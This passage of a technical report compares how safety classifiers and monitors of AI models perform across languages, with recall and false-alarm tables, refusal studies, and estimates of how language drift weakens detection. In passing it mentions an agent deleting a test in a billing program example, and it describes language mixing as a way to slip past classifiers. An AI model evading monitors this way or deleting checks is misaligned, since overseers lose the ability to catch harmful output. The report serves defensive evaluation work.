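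The language also affects how awkward the position is. The models Qi and colleagues tested almost always reasoned in English when asked, but often ignored requests for French. They would probably have used English anyway, so complying took little control over the trace. A model that is poor at reshaping its reasoning may therefore still suit an operator who wants English. But if an operator's reviewers read only Swahili, the model must be able to depart from its usual habits on request, which gives the operator more reason to worry about what else it can be told to do.

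Developers could add language instructions to the controllability tests to find out how closely the two abilities are linked. They would compare how well successive versions of a model follow instructions about language and instructions about content. If compliance with both rose together, it would be safer to set the language by masking tokens, or to translate the finished trace, because neither method relies on the model following instructions.

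## Tests of safety classifiers across languages

A safety classifier performs a simpler task than a monitor that follows a model's reasoning. It scores a prompt or an answer for harm and flags it if the score passes a threshold. This makes classifiers much easier to test in many languages, and several teams have done so. They measure recall and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags.

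### Where a language assumption enters

A classifier can come to depend on the expected language through its training data, even if nobody designed it to. A classifier trained on harmful examples only in English may miss the same requests in Thai. Training on only harmful examples in other languages causes false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a classifier from the company Astroware AI, describes an early design for which the developers translated only the harmful English examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

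A fixed threshold works across languages only if a score means the same thing in each one. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on hateful and harmless statements in 11 languages. One of them, a toxicity classifier with a default threshold of 0.5, typically scored harmless statements at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. As a result, it missed more hateful statements in French (54.3%, compared with 24.6% in Portuguese) and raised more false alarms in Portuguese (57.8%, compared with 41.9% in French).

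A separate threshold for each language could even out these errors, but it wouldn't help the classifier tell hateful statements from harmless ones. Depending on the language, the classifier scored a hateful statement above a harmless one only 52% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Operators make further assumptions when they connect a classifier to other programs. Translating everything into English first assumes that harmful text is still recognisably harmful after translation. Using a language detector to send each text to a specialised classifier assumes that the detector is right, which is doubtful for short or romanised text. Suppose a Hindi classifier catches 90% of harmful Hindi texts and an English one catches 40% of them. If the detector mistakes a fifth of these texts for English, recall on them falls from 90% to 80%. Testing each classifier only in its own language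 would not reveal this misrouting.

False alarms matter because most text is harmless. If one text in 100 is harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate raises 11 false alarms for every harmful text it catches. If the false-alarm rate is higher in one language, reviewers may stop taking alerts in that language seriously.

### Recall and false alarms on the same tests

Sabadin and colleagues used test statements that native-speaking experts had written or checked. The harmful ones express hatred without slurs, swearing or explicit insults, so a classifier can't recognise them from single words. The harmless ones resemble hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The table gives percentages for the two largest systems, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard, a classifier for 17 languages.

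| Language | Qwen3Guard recall | Qwen3Guard false alarms | PolyGuard recall | PolyGuard false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.4 | 26.2 | 99.3 | 60.7 |
| French | 87.9 | 30.3 | 95.0 | 63.0 |
| Mandarin | 75.7 | 23.0 | 94.3 | 61.2 |
| Arabic | 36.6 | 28.7 | 84.1 | 69.0 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 22.9 | 19.9 | 60.0 | 56.7 |

On romanised Hindi, PolyGuard flagged 60.0% of hateful statements but also 56.7% of harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguish the two. Qwen3Guard flagged 22.9% of the hateful statements. Both systems ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one only 54% of the time, so PolyGuard's higher recall doesn't show that it is better at detecting hate. Recall is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate for the same language.

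More capable classifiers did not close the gap. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average correct-ranking rate rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for both larger systems. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. PolyGuard's training had included both languages. The Hindi statements were all in Latin letters, so the test can't separate the effect of the language from that of the script.

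These systems would probably do better at judging requests to AI assistants, which is their intended job, than at moderating hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, which sells its own moderation service.

Classifiers don't always do worse outside English. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq's commercial service on 2,332 messages about fraud, bullying and gambling harm. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned the study. The service received no information about each message's language. The table gives percentages.

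| Language of the message | Number of messages | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6 | 1.3 |
| Ukrainian | 337 | 92.6 | 4.3 |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian | 95 | 97.9 | 0.0 |
| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 83 | 97.6 | 0.0 |

Each translated message has an English original, which allows a direct comparison. The service judged 4 messages correctly only in English and 7 only in Ukrainian, which is not a meaningful difference.

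Recall depended much more on who was speaking than on the language. It was 95.1% for messages from the person doing harm but 63.6% for reports from a third party. Language models wrote all the messages, and those in the main data may have been unusually easy to classify, in Ukrainian as well as in English. The service caught only 19 of 28 harmful English messages from a model family that Tuzhykov had kept out of that data.

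### What a model refuses to do

A model can also prevent harm by refusing a request, before any classifier reads its answer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured these refusals. It did not test a separate classifier, despite the word "guardrails" in its title. If a model answers harmful Swahili requests too readily, it needs a good Swahili classifier, but the study can't show whether a classifier would catch those answers.

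The researchers gave models 315 requests, nearly all harmful, in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four sampling settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Most of the models were small, fast ones from 2024 and 2025. Each configuration answered every request ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

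An overall failure rate mixes several causes. A model may be unsafe in general, a language may be difficult for every model, or one request may cause trouble in one language. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their version gives the probability of a safe answer as

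P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The difficulty of the request in English is β, and α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. The other terms describe the model and the language:

| Term | What it measures | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General safety of the model | Standard deviation of 0.70 across configurations |
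| δ | Adjustment for that model in that language | Standard deviation of 0.38 |
| γ | Difficulty of the language for all models | Up to about 0.7 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of one request in one language | Median size of 0.46, with extremes above 8 |

For example, suppose α is 1 and the model's safety exceeds the difficulty of an English request by 2. The probability of a safe answer is then 88%. In a language with a γ of 0.7, it falls to 79%. If the request also has a τ of 0.46 in that language, it falls to 70%.

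The data alone can't fully separate γ from τ, because making a whole language harder has the same effect as making every request in it harder. To help separate them, the researchers chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language and held τ close to zero for them. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls most other values of τ towards zero. The estimates of γ and τ depend partly on these choices.

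Differences between requests mattered at least as much as differences between languages. Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. A single safety score for Thai would therefore hide most of what an operator needs to know, such as which Thai requests a model fails to refuse.

Some of the largest gaps come from faults in the test. In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire a car" was mistranslated as a request to "warm a car", and its τ was 8.20. Some of the answers that GPT-5.2 graded as unsafe may have been harmless advice. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations mainly produced a few extreme values.

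Some models were less safe in English than in languages with little training data. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations from xAI and all four from DeepSeek. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, and failure to understand the language explained very little of this difference. But GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. An operator therefore can't assume that a model is either more or less safe whenever it switches from English to another language.

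### Two classifiers built for many languages

After the problem with harmless Chinese text, HaloGuard's developers paired each harmful example with a harmless one on the same topic and translated both. The training data cover 46 languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports results for versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, tested on translated and real prompts in 17 languages. The table shows recall, calculated from the reported miss rates. All figures are percentages.

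| Language of the prompts | Smaller model, recall | Smaller model, false alarms | Larger model, recall | Larger model, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7 | 22.1 | 99.7 | 16.1 |
| Ten European languages | 99.0 | 16.2 | 98.7 | 12.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 98.6 | 22.5 | 98.1 | 17.6 |
| Arabic | 98.0 | 22.9 | 97.4 | 17.8 |
| Hindi | 94.2 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 60.7 |
| Thai | 91.3 | 62.7 | 88.0 | 52.6 |

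Recall is high in every language, and the main problem is false alarms in Hindi and Thai, where the smaller model flagged about two-thirds of the harmless prompts. On the same test, it flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and did about as well in most of the other languages. The report describes false alarms as well above the English level in every group, but its English figure of 4.3% comes from a different set of tests.

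The developers' explanation for Hindi and Thai also doesn't fit their data very well. They note that harmful examples make up only 28.7% of the training data for Indian languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share is even lower for European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), which had far fewer false alarms. They also mention that translation models refused to translate some harmful examples, which could have left gaps in the data. To find the cause, they would have to change one part of the training data at a time.

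HaloGuard's developers needed data in every language they wanted to cover. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to avoid this. They started from XLM-R, a model that already represents text in 100 languages, and sorted those languages into eight groups by how similarly the model represents them. They then trained their classifier on translated safety examples in 13 languages, at least one from each group, hoping it would learn to recognise harm in the other 87.

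A classifier trained only on Hindi did almost as well in Assamese as one trained on Assamese (F1 scores of 83.9 and 84.7) and slightly better in Sindhi than one trained on Sindhi (86.1 and 85.6). Training on a related language can therefore replace much of the data a developer would otherwise have to collect.

Bansal and Mishra report F1 scores but no false-alarm rates by language. Recall can still be worked out for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It contains nothing harmless, so every flag is correct and

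recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

The table gives these recall figures as percentages for CREST versions with 279 and 560 million parameters. It also gives F1 scores on JailbreakBench, which has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Of these languages, only English was in the training data.

| Language | HarmBench recall, smaller | HarmBench recall, larger | JailbreakBench F1, smaller | JailbreakBench F1, larger |
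|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9 | 76.8 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 84.3 | 81.9 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Marathi | 70.3 | 80.2 | 71.1 | 73.4 |
| Hausa | 67.2 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 71.5 |
| Georgian | 60.7 | 75.1 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 55.0 | 76.8 | 62.4 | 68.6 |

On HarmBench, the larger version of CREST did about as well in languages it had never trained on as it did in English. However, a classifier that flagged every text would achieve 100% recall on this test. On JailbreakBench, it would score an F1 of 66.7. The smaller version of CREST scored below that in Hausa and Thai, and the larger version scored only slightly above it in Thai. CREST's high recall in some languages may therefore come partly from flagging too many texts.

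CREST's claim to support 100 languages also goes well beyond its published results, which give separate figures for only a fraction of them. Its training examples and most of its tests were machine-translated, so it may be better at recognising harm in translated text than in what people write themselves. The results for both HaloGuard and CREST come from the systems' own developers.

### From a known language to unexpected drift

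In all of these studies, the researchers knew what language each text would be in. A model that drifts might instead write two paragraphs of an answer in English and the third in Thai, or produce broken text that no translator would write. Attackers may also mix languages on purpose to get past a classifier.

Drift also occurs in what a model writes, but HaloGuard and CREST classify only prompts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested classifiers on both prompts and responses. Their test covers 13 language settings and counts a text as unsafe if it breaks a rule taken from regional AI laws or guidelines. They gave two classifiers the relevant rule along with each text. BabelGuard-7B, which they developed, caught 97% of harmful prompts with a professional or official tone but only 49% of harmful responses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72% of those prompts and 44% of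 the harmful responses. Neither raised false alarms on the responses, which were deliberately close to the limits of the rules. High recall on prompts is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will catch harmful responses, even in a language it supports.

In a direct test, researchers would collect answers in which models drifted from the expected language without being told to, and bilingual reviewers would judge which ones were harmful. The researchers would then compare the classifier's errors on these answers with its errors on answers to the same prompts in the expected language. They would also need to record separately how often harmful and harmless answers drifted, because the first rate affects how many harmful answers the classifier misses and the second affects how many harmless ones it flags.

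Recall should be reported separately for the expected language and for other languages, because overall recall depends on how much of the harmful output drifts. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful outputs in the expected language and 60% elsewhere. Its overall recall is the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of harmful outputs in each group, as in the earlier calculation for a monitor.

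| Harmful outputs that drift | Overall recall | Harmful outputs missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 100 |
| 2% | 89.4% | 106 |
| 20% | 84.0% | 160 |
| Half | 75.0% | 250 |

Recall depends most on whether harmful outputs are more likely to drift, which the average drift rate does not show. Suppose a model writes a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful and 20,000 drift, for an average drift rate of 2%. If drift is unrelated to harm, about 20 harmful outputs drift and the classifier misses 106 harmful outputs in total. If 500 of the drifted outputs are harmful, it misses 250, although the average drift rate is still 2%.

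The loss of recall also depends on the classifier. Qwen3Guard's recall in the hate-speech test was 91.4% in English and 22.9% in romanised Hindi, so if half of the harmful text drifted from English into romanised Hindi, overall recall would fall to about 57%. With the smaller HaloGuard model, the same amount of drift from English into Thai would lower recall only from 99.7% to 95.5%. However, this model flags most harmless Thai text, so harmless text that drifted into Thai would cause many false positives.

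There is little evidence on whether language drift and harm occur together. Apollo Research found more foreign words where GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning had broken down into loops, but reasoning can break down without being harmful. The refusal study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because users chose the language and the least safe language varied between models.

### Comparing the remedies

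Multilingual training deals with the problem most directly, since a classifier that works equally well in every language can be used without predicting which one will appear. Training takes relatively little computing power, with 8 hours on two processors for the smaller HaloGuard model and 31 hours for the larger one. Good data are harder to get. One model used for translation answered with a refusal in Swahili, which the developers' checks accepted as a harmless example. Another produced repetitive text in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. An automatic check of Amharic translations rejected 29 out of 30 accurate ones, so the developers stopped using it for that language.

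Training on more languages can also make a classifier worse in English. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, recall on English tests fell when harmless translations made up too much of the training data, so the developers had to limit how many examples each language contributed. The usual problem with multilingual training is uneven coverage, as in Hindi and Thai. An operator can find these gaps only by testing each language on both harmful and harmless text.

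Translating text before classification lets an operator keep a well-tested English classifier. It adds a step, and therefore delay, for every text or for every text in another language. It fails when the translation loses the harmful meaning. In the refusal study, a question about drugging someone's drink became, in the Chinese version, a question about secretly drinking it. Native speakers checked 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and rated 40 of them as poor or unintelligible, although the dataset was supposed to contain human translations.

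A language model used for translation may also refuse to translate harmful text. HaloGuard's developers typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in each language to such refusals. If an operator's system passed a refusal to the classifier, the classifier would receive a polite, harmless sentence and let the original through. The operator can reduce both risks by treating refusals as alerts and classifying the original as well as the translation, but flagging a text when either version looks harmful will produce more false alarms.

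Flagging unexpected languages takes much less work, since it needs only a language identification program. Most of the work is dealing with the flags. If 2% of a million outputs drift into an unexpected language, the program raises 20,000 flags, nearly all of them for harmless text. If it also mislabels 1% of the other outputs, it adds 9,800 more. It will miss many short switches between languages, and it won't detect harmful text in the expected language.

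A flag can still restore most of the lost recall if it sends the text to a classifier that works in that language. In the hypothetical example, suppose half of the harmful outputs drift, the program flags 95% of those, and a second classifier catches 90% of the outputs it receives. Overall recall then rises from 75% to about 89%. Blocking every flagged output would catch more harmful outputs but would also block legitimate translations and quotations.

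Regenerating the answer in the expected language needs no extra classifier, but it adds the cost and delay of a second attempt. The second attempt may also drift, because the cause is often in the prompt or the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, seldom returned to English when users did, even when given a rule to do so. Two drifted answers in a row may therefore be more common than the one prompt in 2,500 expected if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of drifting.

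Even when a second attempt succeeds, the model writes a new answer instead of translating the first, so a harmful plan in the first answer may not appear in the second. If the operator discards the first answer, nobody will check it. With an agent, regeneration has to happen before the model acts. In the billing program example, a second explanation in English would not restore a test that the agent had already deleted.
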